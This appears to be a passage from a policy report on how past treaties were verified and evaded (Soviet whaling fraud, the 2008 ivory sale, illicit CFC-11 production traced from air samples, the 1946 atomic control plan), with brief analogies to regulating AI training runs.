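No government formally accused the Soviet Union of false reporting. Norwegian whalers and officials discussed the matter among themselves in 1960, but feared the Soviet Union would leave the convention if Norway accused it openly. The three scientists assessing the stocks found the Soviet figures so odd that they left most of them out. Ivashchenko and Clapham conclude that many people at the IWC knew about the cheating but probably had no idea how large it was.

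In November 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to President Yeltsin, revealed the illegal whaling to a conference of marine biologists. The fleets had orders to destroy the whale passports once the scientists had finished with them, but Science (2009) reported that a biologist named Dmitry Tormosov hid more than 57,000 in his potato cellar. His records and those of other biologists let the IWC correct most of the Antarctic figures.

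### What the observers changed

Norway proposed putting foreign observers on factory ships in the mid-1950s, but the International Whaling Commission did not do so until 1972. The Soviet Union delayed the plan for years, first by insisting on observers from communist countries and later by demanding a larger quota in return. A secret Soviet report from 1961 explains why. It includes an estimate that 60% of the whales Soviet fleets killed in the Antarctic were taken against the rules, and a prediction that those catches would end once observers arrived.

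Most of the illegal catches ended after the 1971–72 season, the last before the observers arrived. That season, the Soviet Antarctic fleets took 2,134 units against a quota of less than 1,000, as well as 11,221 sperm whales. They could still find far more whales than they were allowed to take, so a shortage of whales does not explain why the large illegal catches stopped.

Japanese records also suggest that the observers made a difference. *What's the catch?* compares Japan's reported catches from the North Pacific with the true Soviet records. Japan reported that 97% of the female sperm whales it killed in 1968 and 1969 were of legal size, while the true Soviet figure was under 7%. For Japan's reports to be true, its fleets would have had to be up to nine times better than the Soviet fleets at finding large females, even after adjusting for effort. The share of large females that Japan reported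 fell markedly after 1972, which suggests that the earlier lengths were false.

But the observer scheme had an obvious weakness. Japan and the Soviet Union placed observers on each other's fleets while Japan was buying Soviet whale meat at sea. Some observers ignored violations. Officers also invited observers to a cabin for food and vodka while the crew dealt with an illegal whale, which took about half an hour. According to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*, Soviet whalers killed at least 17 blue whales in the scheme's first year. One fleet also recorded three minke whales as two larger ones so that the weight of the products matched the recorded catch. Brownell, Ivashchenko and colleagues therefore advise against using the same scheme if commercial whaling resumes, in *Implications of SC/61/IA 20*, a 2009 paper for the IWC's scientists.

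### Why the IWC stopped commercial whaling

In 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. The IWC at first refused and tried to manage each whale stock separately, but its scientists often disagreed about how many whales there were. Opposition to whaling grew in Western countries, most of which no longer had a whaling industry, and many governments with no whalers joined the IWC. In 1982 its members voted by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 seasons. This was formally a pause, to be reviewed by 1990, but it has now lasted four decades.

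The full extent of the Soviet fraud cannot have influenced the vote, because it stayed secret for another 11 years. Delegates had suspicions, and many had little confidence in the whaling countries, but by then they could also see that the lawful quotas had failed. Whalers killed more than 250,000 fin whales in the Southern Ocean during the 1950s, of which the Soviet Union took only a small part. Perfect enforcement of the limits would have saved many humpbacks but would not have prevented the fin whale's decline.

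Uncertain estimates of whale numbers and changed opinion therefore explain the moratorium better than unenforceable quotas do. The fraud probably contributed indirectly. It reduced several populations and corrupted the catch figures scientists needed to estimate the rest, which strengthened the case for stopping whaling until they knew more.

### Whale meat under the moratorium

The Soviet Union, Norway and Japan objected to the moratorium. The last Soviet fleet stopped in 1987, partly because it was expensive to maintain, but Norway still hunts whales commercially under its objection. Japan withdrew its objection, then killed thousands of whales under a clause that lets governments issue permits for research whaling. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the permits for Japan's Antarctic program were not for purposes of scientific research. Japan left the IWC in 2019 and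 resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

Japanese shops could lawfully sell meat from the research catch, from whales that had died in fishing nets, and from stock frozen before the moratorium. Shoppers could not tell which species the meat came from, so meat from protected species could be sold alongside it undetected. In 1993 the geneticists Scott Baker and Stephen Palumbi checked for this by buying whale products in Japanese shops and comparing the products' DNA with samples from known species. Most of the lawful supply was minke whale, but they also found fin and humpback. Some of that meat might have been frozen before the moratorium, so the species alone did not prove a recent violation.

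Later surveys identified individual whales. Baker and colleagues bought minke meat in South Korea between 1999 and 2003, when fishermen could sell only whales caught by accident. The fewer whales on the market, the more often meat from the same animal would turn up. They estimated that about 827 whales had entered the market, based on the number of repeats and how long meat from one whale stayed on sale. The official figure for accidental catches was 458. Ivashchenko and Clapham report that surveys in both countries have consistently found illegal or otherwise inappropriate products.

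Investigators can buy whale meat in shops and test its DNA without the whaler's permission, which they would need to inspect a catch at sea. These tests are less useful for identifying the person responsible, because the meat may have been resold several times, and they cannot detect a whale whose meat never reaches a shop. They would have missed many of the whales the Soviet fleet killed, because crews often kept only the blubber and threw the rest overboard.

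### A way to set quotas, but no agreed way to check them

The IWC's scientists developed a better method for setting catch limits, the Revised Management Procedure, which the IWC accepted in 1994. It calculates a limit from past catches and whale surveys, and the limit is lower when the surveys are less certain. This was a major change, because under the old system governments had used uncertainty as a reason to keep killing whales. If a stock has fallen below 54% of its original size, the limit is zero. The scientists tested the procedure on simulated whale populations, including cases where the data were wrong.

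The IWC did not use the procedure, because its members first wanted to agree on rules for inspection and enforcement. The procedure and these rules were together to form the Revised Management Scheme. Joji Morishita, a Japanese official, argued in 2006 that existing oversight was adequate and that countries opposed to whaling were deliberately delaying an agreement. Clapham and several other scientists replied that Japan and other whaling countries had caused one of the biggest delays by refusing to accept transparent monitoring. For example, Norway and Japan kept DNA records of lawfully killed whales but did not let outsiders check them against meat on sale. The talks reached an impasse in 2006. Both explanations may be partly right, since a government that opposes all whaling has little reason to help make whaling limits enforceable.

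People also disagree about how much inspection whaling now needs. Lars Walløe, a whale scientist at the University of Oslo, told Science that whalers now hunt for meat and have less incentive to deceive than when they hunted for oil. That may be true of Norway's small industry, but the Korean survey suggests that meat can be enough of an incentive to deceive.

### When only the holder can check

The Soviet government had an almost complete count of its own violations. The IWC needed evidence that the fisheries ministry could not alter, such as tags, surveys of living whales and reports by observers from a country with no interest in the catch. A company could deceive an AI regulator in the same way, by keeping an accurate log of its computation for its engineers and sending the regulator a false one.

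Under a ban without exceptions, the IWC would not have needed to count catches, because any factory fleet seen whaling would have been breaking the rule, and factory ships are hard to hide. The moratorium lost part of this advantage once whale meat could again come legally from research permits and accidental catches.

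## Legal ivory sales and the dispute over whether they raised poaching

Carved ivory from a poached elephant looks the same as ivory from one that died naturally, so buyers and customs officers rely on paperwork to tell them apart. Like whale meat, ivory can therefore show whether legal sales displace illegal ones or give them cover. The best evidence comes from 2008, when China and Japan bought stockpiled African ivory while field teams were already counting dead elephants. Researchers using those counts still disagree about whether the sale increased poaching.

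### From the 1989 ban to the legal sales

In 1989, member countries of the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) banned international trade in African elephant ivory but let each country decide whether to allow domestic sales. *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity* (Hsiang and Sekar, 2016) reports that poaching slowed for several years and many herds recovered. By the mid-1990s poaching was increasing again, possibly because more people in Asia could afford ivory.

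Southern African governments held large stocks of ivory, mostly from elephants that had died naturally. CITES let Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe sell some of theirs to Japan in 1999, partly as a reward for protecting their herds. Without poaching data from before the sale, nobody could measure its effect. CITES then set up a program called Monitoring the Illegal Killing of Elephants (MIKE), in which field teams record the carcasses they find at 79 sites in Africa and Asia.

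China wanted to take part in the next sale, so in 2004 it set up a system of ivory registration and licenses. A CITES technical team called the system "demonstrably effective" the following year, but the CITES committee in charge refused China's request because so much smuggled ivory went there. China failed again in 2007, when the vote tied six to six, but the committee approved it in July 2008. That autumn China bought 62 tons and Japan 45 tons from South Africa and the three earlier sellers. Both governments released the ivory gradually to their home markets.

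### Two predictions

Supporters of the sale expected legal ivory to take customers from smugglers, which would lower the illegal price and make elephants less worth killing. Opponents expected smugglers to pass off poached ivory as legal. They also feared that people who had avoided ivory because of the ban would start buying it again. Hsiang and Sekar put all three effects into one model, which comes to:

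change in illegal ivory = Q × (−s + as + bd) / (s + d)

*Q* is the amount of ivory sold legally, in kilograms. When the illegal price rises by a dollar, poachers supply *s* kilograms more and buyers want *d* kilograms less. Each kilogram sold legally adds *a* kilograms to the demand for illegal ivory and gives smugglers enough cover to supply *b* kilograms more at the same price.

If a and b are zero, legal sales always reduce poaching, though by less than the amount sold. With invented values of 4 for s and 10 for d, 100 kilograms of legal ivory displace only 29 kilograms of illegal ivory, because the lower price attracts other buyers. If each legal kilogram also gives cover to half a kilogram of smuggled ivory, the sale instead increases poached ivory by 7 kilograms. Q changes the size of the effect but not its direction, so in this model a sale cannot fail only because it is too small.

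Poachers seem to respond weakly to price. Do, Levchenko and colleagues (2021), in *The price elasticity of African elephant poaching*, estimate an elasticity of 0.4, so a 10% lower price reduces the supply of poached ivory by about 4%. Legal sales may therefore make ivory cheaper without saving many elephants. A large and steady supply could still help. Farah and Boyce (2015), in *Elephants and Mammoths*, conclude that poaching would have been worse in 2010–2012 without Russia's exports of mammoth ivory. Russia exported about 80 tons a year, three-quarters of the amount sold in the whole 2008 sale.

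### The jump in 2008

Hsiang and Sekar measured poaching as the share of elephant carcasses found at a site that were poached, a ratio known as PIKE. A count of poached elephants would rise if the herd grew or rangers searched harder. Those changes affect all carcasses alike, so they largely cancel out in the ratio.

The data cover 77 sites in 38 countries from 2003 to 2013. Hsiang and Sekar subtracted each site's average, fitted one trend to the years before 2008 and another to the years from 2008 on, and measured the gap between the two trends. If everything else that affects poaching changed gradually, a sudden gap would be the effect of the sale.

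PIKE averaged 0.34 before 2008 and 0.50 afterwards. In the model with separate trends, the jump was 0.13, with a standard error of about 0.05. At an average site, that corresponds to about 12 poached elephants a year instead of 7, an increase of 66%. Models based directly on carcass counts gave increases of 46% to 50%. The jump was similar in Africa and Asia, but only the African result was statistically significant.

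Smuggling also increased. Ivory takes months to travel from the bush to a port, so Hsiang and Sekar looked for a change from 2009. Seizures in African countries rose from an average of 4.8 to 8.4 per country per year, an estimated increase of 71% after allowing for the existing trend. Worldwide, the average weight of ivory seized per country roughly doubled. Hsiang and Sekar treat this only as supporting evidence, because customs officers may have searched harder. They also distrust a jump in China's seizures, because China began counting small personal items in 2009.

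The financial crisis, which also began around 2008, might have led investors to buy ivory as a store of value or made rural people more willing to poach. But Hsiang and Sekar found no jump that year in Chinese sales of gold, jewelry or diamonds, or in the available figures on poached rhinos, tigers and leopards.

CITES approved China as a buyer in July, but the public poaching figures are yearly, so they cannot show whether poaching rose before or after the decision. Hsiang and Sekar asked for monthly figures, which CITES could not release under its agreements with the countries that collect them.

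### The dispute over small sites

In *A Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (CITES, 2016), the scientists who advise CITES on the data rejected Hsiang and Sekar's study. In their analysis, poaching rose steadily from 2006 to 2011, apart from a dip in 2009, and did not jump in 2008. They gave more weight to sites where teams had found more carcasses, whereas Hsiang and Sekar had weighted all sites equally.

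*To trade or not to trade elephant ivory*, by Do, Levchenko and Ma, explains why this matters. Of the 77 sites, 24 averaged fewer than three carcasses, while seven large sites accounted for about half of all the poached elephants. At a site with three carcasses, PIKE can rise from one third to two thirds if a ranger reclassifies one of them as poached. The jump appeared only at the smaller sites. When Do, Levchenko and Ma randomly reclassified seven of the nearly 1,000 carcasses from 2008 as not poached, all at the smallest sites, the jump was no longer statistically significant.

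They suspect that a European grant for MIKE paid for training that helped rangers recognize more poaching. That could explain part of the increase, but the share of carcasses with no known cause of death fell gradually, and a gradual decline would not by itself produce a sudden jump.

Hsiang and Sekar (2016) object in *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species* that weighting by each year's carcasses biases the result. If a site has 10 natural deaths every year, plus 5 poached elephants in a quiet year and 30 in a bad one, the bad year counts almost three times as much as the quiet one simply because there was more poaching. They instead weighted each site by its average carcass count over all years and got a jump of 0.128, almost the same as before.

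They also reject the complaint in the blog post *A statistically robust method for analyzing illegal elephant poaching* (2016) that linear regression is unsuitable for a ratio that must lie between 0 and 1. They reply that their model's errors were close to normally distributed. McKenzie's *Weekly links September 30* quotes their response to the finding that the jump appeared only at small sites. They say this finding came from statistical and coding errors, and that the jump also appears at sites with many carcasses. Do and his co-authors then answered with their own code and data, according to *The debate over poached elephants* (2016).

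Ivory prices are a more serious problem for Hsiang and Sekar's argument. Do and colleagues found no marked change in raw ivory prices in Africa or China in 2008. In Hsiang and Sekar's model, the Chinese price could stay level because new demand would raise it while easier smuggling lowered it. But easier smuggling into China gives an African poacher no reason to kill more elephants unless traders pay him more. At an elasticity of 0.4, they would have to pay about three and a half times as much to get 66% more ivory. Price records for an illegal trade are patchy, but a rise that large should still show up in them.

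The CITES advisers listed other possible causes, including cheaper shipping. Hsiang and Sekar reply that shipping was expensive in 2008 and became cheap only in 2009. *Ivory cycles* (2014) describes research by Brendan Moyle, who thinks criminals took advantage of instability in Central Africa to move ivory out and stockpile it. *Dissecting the Illegal Ivory Trade* instead attributes the growth in smuggling mainly to demand in China and Thailand.

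Both sides agree that poaching was higher in the years after 2008 than before. Whether it jumped that year depends on how much weight the small sites should get. Given the prices and the yearly data, the evidence that the sale caused a jump is weaker than the evidence that there was one. But neither analysis shows the lasting fall that supporters of the sale had predicted. The dip in 2009 may not reflect less poaching, because a drought killed many elephants at two Kenyan sites, which lowered the share of dead elephants that had been poached. The legal ivory could have prevented an even larger rise, but there is no evidence in these data that it did.

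### How licensed shops sold smuggled ivory

The evidence that criminals abused China's licensing system is more direct. The government was the only source of new legal ivory, which it sold to carvers and through state retailers. Every carving larger than a trinket needed an identity card with a photograph.

In a 2012 article that Hsiang and Sekar quote, the journalist Bryan Christy described how dealers sold carvings but kept the cards, then reused the cards for carvings made from smuggled ivory. One card could fit several objects because the photographs were tiny and many carvings had similar religious or traditional designs. People also bought and sold the cards. A dealer who always kept the card could reuse it any number of times, but it is unclear how much ivory was laundered this way.

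A CITES mission in March 2008 found "no irregularities" in Shanghai's tourist area, but inspectors would have had trouble noticing a smuggled carving next to a matching card. Shoppers had the same difficulty, and some may have bought illegal ivory by mistake.

### After China closed its market

China began to restrict its ivory trade in 2015 and closed the domestic market at the end of 2017, which made almost any ivory on sale illegal.

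*No Trade, No Killing* (Shi, Xu and Zhou, 2024) finds that poaching fell by 50% when the ban took effect and that seizures also fell. It finds no rush to smuggle ivory before the deadline. But other figures suggest the decline started earlier. According to the state-owned newspaper China Daily, PIKE dropped from about 69% to 39% after China and the United States announced in 2015 that they would ban the trade.

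Ivory prices also fell. *Outcomes* (2025), a report by the Elephant Protection Initiative, which campaigned for closure, places a sharp drop after the market closed. EMS Foundation's *The impacts on levels of illegal killing of elephants* dates the start of the fall to 2015, and puts raw ivory at about $1,200 a kilogram in 2014 and $700 later. Traders may have anticipated the ban, or demand may have weakened for other reasons. At an elasticity of 0.4, a price fall of that size would reduce poaching by only about a fifth. If poaching halved, something else probably contributed, such as better protection of the herds.

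Chinese consumers became less willing to buy ivory, or at least less willing to say they would. In a survey of more than 2,000 people funded by the conservation group WWF, 72% said they would not buy ivory, up from 50% before the ban (Bale 2018). Some of the trade moved to neighboring countries, according to George Wright Society's *Study shows that national ban on ivory trade has cut*. *Assessing the integration of social marketing principles in ivory demand management interventions* reports that in 2019 officials seized 7.5 tons of ivory in China, 8.8 tons in Singapore and 9.1 tons in Vietnam. These seizures were among the largest ever recorded, so smugglers were still moving ivory in bulk two years after China closed its market.

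### What would have made laundering harder

The card system might have worked better if each carving had carried a permanent number. China put the number on a separate card, and trinkets did not need a card.

The authorities could also have canceled each card when its carving was sold. If buyers had been required to register the card number, a second sale under the same number would have alerted the authorities. A permit for an AI training run could be reused in the same way if it named only a company and an amount of computation, because the company could show it to explain whichever run an inspector found. To prevent this, the permit would have to specify which chips the company may use and when, which is possible only if the regulator can identify individual chips.

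It also helps if no new goods can enter the legal stock, and China came closer to meeting this condition. It had bought a fixed 62 tons, and CITES had agreed not to consider further sales by the four African countries for nine years. Officials could in principle have compared the weight of carvings sold with the weight of tusks released. But when a dealer keeps the card for a carving he has sold, the carving still appears to be in stock, so the legal supply seems to last longer than it does.

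Carbon dating can estimate when an elephant died without relying on the dealer's word. Hsiang and Sekar cite a study of ivory from 14 seizures, which found that the elephants had typically died about 19 months before the seizure. All the ivory in the 2008 sale came from elephants that had already died, so if a licensed shop has ivory from an elephant that died later, it could not have come from that sale. The test would not catch ivory that poachers had taken before 2008 and stored.

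From 2015, Thailand allowed sales only of ivory from registered captive Asian elephants and banned trade in African ivory. *Systematic review of the impact of restrictive wildlife trade measures* describes a decline in the number of Bangkok shops selling ivory and the number of items on display. Those counts cover only the open trade, so they cannot show whether dealers laundered less ivory or moved it out of sight.

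## The ban on CFC-11 and the secret production found from air samples

Whalers and ivory dealers could hide unlawful goods among lawful ones. After 2010, makers of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had almost no lawful production in which to hide unlawful output, because an international treaty had ended it. Factories in China still made the gas secretly. Scientists discovered the breach from air samples, some collected in Hawaii.

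### From limits to a phase-out

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. They drift up to the stratosphere, where their chlorine destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, at first only limited them. *Article 2A*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, required industrialized countries to freeze production at its 1986 level, cut it to 25% of that level from 1994 and stop it from 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

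The treaty let members agree to exceptions for essential uses, and industrialized countries could keep producing a limited amount for developing countries until 2010. The treaty also exempts feedstock, a chemical that a factory uses up in making another one. The Ozone Secretariat's instructions define production as the amount made, minus the amounts destroyed and used entirely as feedstock. Under this definition, a country that makes 10,000 tonnes of a CFC, turns 9,000 into other chemicals and destroys 1,000 has produced none.

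Under *Article 7*, each government reports its production within nine months of the end of the year, listing feedstock, destroyed amounts and trade separately. The Ozone Secretariat uses these figures to calculate whether the country has kept to its limits. It depends on national reports, as the whaling commission did, and a government cannot report a factory it doesn't know about.

### The black market of the 1990s

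The different deadlines created an opportunity for smugglers. Owners of older refrigerators and car air conditioners in rich countries still needed CFCs, while China raised its output from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 in 1996. CFC-12, a refrigerant, cost $2 a kilogram in China and sold for $35 in the European Union, according to *Crime and Crime Again* (2023) by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group. American authorities estimated that smugglers brought 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes of CFC-12 into the United States in 1994 and 1995.

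Smugglers used the treaty's exceptions as cover. Countries could trade recycled CFCs freely, so dealers described new gas as recycled. One company in Britain obtained a European license to import 2,000 tonnes of recycled CFCs from Russia, where factories still made new CFCs and nobody had a reason to recover old ones. Other dealers declared that their cargo was only passing through on its way to Latin America, then sold it in the United States. A Chinese exporter told EIA's undercover investigators that some clients asked him to make the gas less pure so that it would look recycled. The German company Taifun disguised its gas less carefully. A Belgian customer noticed Chinese markings on its cylinders, and tests showed the gas was too clean to have come from old equipment.

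Prices also suggested smuggling. When the EU stopped production in January 1995, the refrigeration industry expected CFCs to become much more expensive, but The Independent reported that most prices had stayed flat or risen slowly. The price of R502, a CFC refrigerant that Russia did not make, rose rapidly.

In 1997 the treaty's members agreed to license imports and exports, but this did not stop all smuggling. In 2005 a Chinese exporter who had used up his license offered EIA's investigators more CFC-12, packed and labeled as a legal substitute. As the remaining lawful plants closed, however, smugglers had fewer places to buy new gas and fewer ways to explain where it came from.

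### How scientists noticed the new emissions

CFC-11 stays in the air for decades. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) uses an average lifetime of 57.5 years, at which natural processes would destroy about 1.7% of the gas a year. From 2002 to 2012 the concentration fell by only 0.85% a year, so emissions must have been replacing about half of what was lost. Old products, mainly foam, still held some 1.4 million tonnes in 2008 and leaked steadily. As they emptied, the concentration should have fallen faster, but after 2012 the decline slowed by about half.

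The concentration of CFC-11 can fall more slowly without a rise in emissions if air moves differently between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere, where the gas breaks down. Montzka and colleagues, most of whom worked at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, therefore looked for other signs of a new source.

Researchers compared CFC-11 concentrations in the two hemispheres. Most CFC-11 enters the air in the north and takes time to spread south, so a new northern source widens the gap between the hemispheres. The gap grew by 50%, but it did not grow in computer simulations that kept emissions constant after 2012.

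The researchers also examined air samples from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, where autumn winds bring pollution from eastern Asia. Since 2009, two other industrial gases from that region had risen and fallen together in the samples every autumn. CFC-11 began to follow the same pattern only after 2012, which suggested that it was now coming from the same region.

The team estimated that emissions had risen from 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. The simulations suggested that changes in air movement might account for up to half of the increase. A 2021 analysis corrected for air movement and still found an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 7,000.

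The increase began around 2013. Montzka presented the slowdown at two scientific meetings in 2016, when it was still unclear whether emissions or air movement had caused it. *Nature* received the paper in November 2017 and published it in May 2018, so the secret production had probably gone on for about five years before the public learned of it.

### Why more CFC-11 meant that someone had broken the rule

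Governments had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006, so a rise of 13,000 tonnes in annual emissions pointed to a breach of the treaty. The rise would have been hard to interpret if the treaty had allowed countries to make, say, 50,000 tonnes a year. Lawful factories might have leaked more, or their customers might have switched to products that release the gas sooner. Investigators would have needed reliable production figures from every country to show that anyone had exceeded a limit.

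The main innocent explanation was that CFC-11 was leaking from old foam. This would have required the share of stored gas escaping each year to double over 15 years and rise substantially after 2012, which Montzka and colleagues considered improbable. Demolishing old buildings also releases CFC-11, but that should have increased emissions first in the rich countries that had used most of the gas in the 1970s, and American emissions were falling. Factories can also make CFC-11 by accident while producing other chemicals, but the team expected the amounts to be small and expected factories to capture most of the gas. The remaining explanation was new, unreported production.

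Old foam still limited what air samples could reveal, because it leaked tens of thousands of tonnes of CFC-11 a year and nobody knew exactly how much. The increase of 13,000 tonnes was only about two and a half times its margin of error. Secret production a quarter as large might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### From Hawaii to the foam factories

EIA sent investigators to China and published its findings in July 2018, less than two months after the *Nature* paper. That month, it told a meeting of the treaty's members that 18 of the 21 companies surveyed had confirmed using CFC-11 to make foam. The 18 were spread across ten provinces. Traders told EIA that most of China's foam industry still preferred the gas because it was cheaper and worked better. Some companies made it themselves, while others bought it from factories in undisclosed locations.

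EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) calculates that the CFC-11 use these companies described could explain most of the emissions. The calculation is weaker evidence than the companies' admissions because it relies on what a few executives and traders claimed about the whole industry. Laboratory tests later found CFC-11 in foam samples that some of the companies provided.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, located much of the new source without visiting a factory. They used frequent measurements from two stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which often receive air from China. When the concentration rose at a station, weather data showed where the air had been over the previous days. The team repeated this for many pollution events and used computer models to find the pattern of emissions that best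 fitted the measurements.

*How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, a Dialogue Earth article by members of the team, reports that eastern China released about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than before. The increase came mainly from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces and accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise.

The Environmental Investigation Agency reported that, after its investigation, Chinese authorities had identified illegal production and use of CFC-11, and that the plastics industry's association had asked companies to boycott illegal blowing agents. China carried out inspections in late 2018 and 2019 and announced stricter enforcement. The inspectors found little CFC-11 production compared with the quantities in the air.

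Emissions nevertheless fell quickly. The table gives estimates published in 2021, in tonnes a year.

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 ± 10,000 | 7,200 ± 1,500 |
| 2014–2017 (world: 2014–2018) | 69,000 ± 10,000 | about 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 ± 10,000 | 5,000 ± 1,000 |

The uncertainties in world emissions look large because nobody knows CFC-11's exact lifetime. An error in the assumed lifetime shifts every year's figure in the same direction, so scientists know how much emissions changed between years better than they know the total for any one year. From 2018 to 2019, world emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000.

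It is less clear how much of the fall resulted from the discovery. Manufacturers make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, and often make CFC-12 alongside it. Eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 were higher than expected after 2013, then fell one to two years before its CFC-11 emissions did. That suggests CFC-11 production was already declining during 2017 and 2018, so some of it may have stopped before the *Nature* paper appeared. The publicity and inspections probably explain much of the rest of the fall. The pandemic cannot explain it, because emissions had returned to their old level before the end of 2019.

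### What the air samples could not show

Investigators could use the air samples to trace the gas to a region, but not to a company. Rigby told Eos, a science magazine, that the signal becomes more diffuse with distance from the source. To punish anyone, the authorities still needed to find a plant, storage tanks or sales records. Each secret producer's chance of being punished may have stayed low even after the world knew that someone was making CFC-11.

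Detection instead put pressure on China's government, which could send inspectors into factories and had a reputation to protect. Such pressure works if a government wants to enforce the rule or can be embarrassed into doing so. It would have worked less well against the Soviet fisheries ministry, which organized the violations itself.

The stations in South Korea and Japan could measure emissions well only from eastern China, where about 35% of the country's people live. Eastern China accounted for 60% of the fall in world emissions, give or take 30 percentage points. Some of the remaining emissions probably came from elsewhere, but no station was close enough to show where.

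The air samples did not show how much CFC-11 the factories had made, because most of it was still inside foam. Scientists worked backwards from the emissions and estimated production at 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. By 2020 this production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 to the world's foam, and it will leak out for decades. Three years after the discovery, EIA (2021) still listed the scale of the emissions and the amount stored in foam among the most important unknowns.

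The feedstock exemption leaves a similar gap for other gases. In 2019, factories made close to a million tonnes of HCFC-22, a refrigerant that the treaty is phasing out more slowly, and more than 70% of it was for lawful use as feedstock. EIA worries that companies could divert some of this feedstock to the black market. Air samples would be little help in detecting this, because a leak of diverted gas looks the same as a leak from a lawful plant.

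### A trace that the producers could not suppress

The secret producers could falsify labels and keep their factories out of official reports, but they could not stop the gas from escaping. By industry estimates, manufacturers may lose 4% to 10% of CFC-11 during production, and foam makers may lose another 17% to 50% while blowing the foam. A producer might have repaired its own leaks, but it did not control its customers' equipment, and the finished foam would leak anyway. Wind carried the gas to stations in other countries, where scientists could measure it without anyone's permission.

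The air samples could be collected without access to the factories or their products. Most of the evidence in the whaling and ivory cases required some access, such as meat from a shop for DNA tests or a place on the ship for observers. The air samples were also harder to corrupt than an observer, since two independent networks measured CFC-11 around the world and either could have exposed an error in the other's results.

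A hidden training run would stand out less than the CFC-11 did, because lawful data centers also draw power and give off heat. Damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount of gas released over many years, so an undetected small producer did little harm, and governments could still prevent most of the damage after a five-year delay. An authority trying to stop a dangerous model, however, would have to find a single violation within the weeks or months that training takes.

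## Atomic energy: the 1946 control plan and the limits on nuclear tests

New CFC-11 in the air was good evidence of a breach because governments had ended almost all lawful production. In 1946 an American panel proposed to control atomic energy on the same principle. It wanted to take uranium mines, enrichment plants and most large reactors out of national control, so that any country running one would give a clear warning that it wanted a bomb. Governments could not agree on the plan and later built a system in which countries run such plants under inspection. They also agreed to limit the size of nuclear tests in 1974 and to ban them all in 1996, which allows a comparison between a threshold and a total ban.

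### The case against relying on inspection

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium, which forms inside reactors, or a larger amount of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that splits easily. Enrichment plants separate uranium-235 from the common form. In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, asked five consultants how to control these materials. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

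The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal report starts with the obvious rule, under which every country promises not to make bombs and inspectors check. It gives the unanimous conclusion that this rule would fail if countries kept their atomic plants. The argument has six premises.

1. Peaceful and military work are the same for most of the way. A reactor that produces heat also produces plutonium. Under a ban on bombs alone, a country can build up almost everything it needs without breaking the rule, and its neighbors have only its word about what comes next.

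2. Checking a lawful plant for misuse takes a huge effort. The report gives an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single enrichment plant. They would have to question staff of every rank as well as read the instruments, and someone would need to keep track of where scientists worked.

3. Inspectors who only inspect fall behind. The best scientists would not want a job that consisted of looking for bad faith, and an inspector cannot search for a factory that works on a principle he has never heard of.

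4. Suspicion gives countries a reason to cheat. A government that thinks its rival has a secret program is likely to start one.

5. The dangerous activities are few. Nobody can start a chain reaction without uranium, and rich deposits occur only under special geological conditions. Besides mining and refining, the list includes enrichment, making plutonium and research on atomic explosives.

6. A forbidden plant is easier to recognize than a misused one. If no country may mine uranium, nobody has to find out what a mine is for, because opening it is already a "red light".

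Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants. There would be no lawful national plants, the equivalent of the 1,000 lawful clusters in the earlier example, and this would eliminate most of the false alarms.

They also considered a complete ban on atomic energy, but thought that enforcing it would take "an army of inspectors roaming the earth" and still provide no security. A ban would also mean giving up electric power and radioactive materials for medicine. An agency that did research and built reactors would attract better staff than a police force, and its engineers would be among the first to learn of a new way to make bomb material.

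### What countries could do under license

Countries and companies could do the safe work under license. Barnard and colleagues counted three activities as safe: using radioactive tracers in research, running small research reactors, and generating power in larger reactors whose fuel was unsuitable for bombs. The Authority would lease out the fuel and approve each reactor's design. Its engineers would visit to give technical advice and check that nobody had changed anything. If the Authority suspected a secret plant somewhere it had no right to enter, it might ask an international court for access.

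The safe reactors needed fuel that only the Authority's dangerous reactors could make. Barnard and colleagues estimated that for each kilowatt a licensed reactor produced, the Authority's reactors would have to produce about one kilowatt. About half of all atomic power would therefore be an international monopoly.

A government could still seize the Authority's plants on its territory. The consultants did not expect a guard force to prevent this, so they proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries. A seizure would give the other countries an unmistakable warning, and they could use similar plants of their own.

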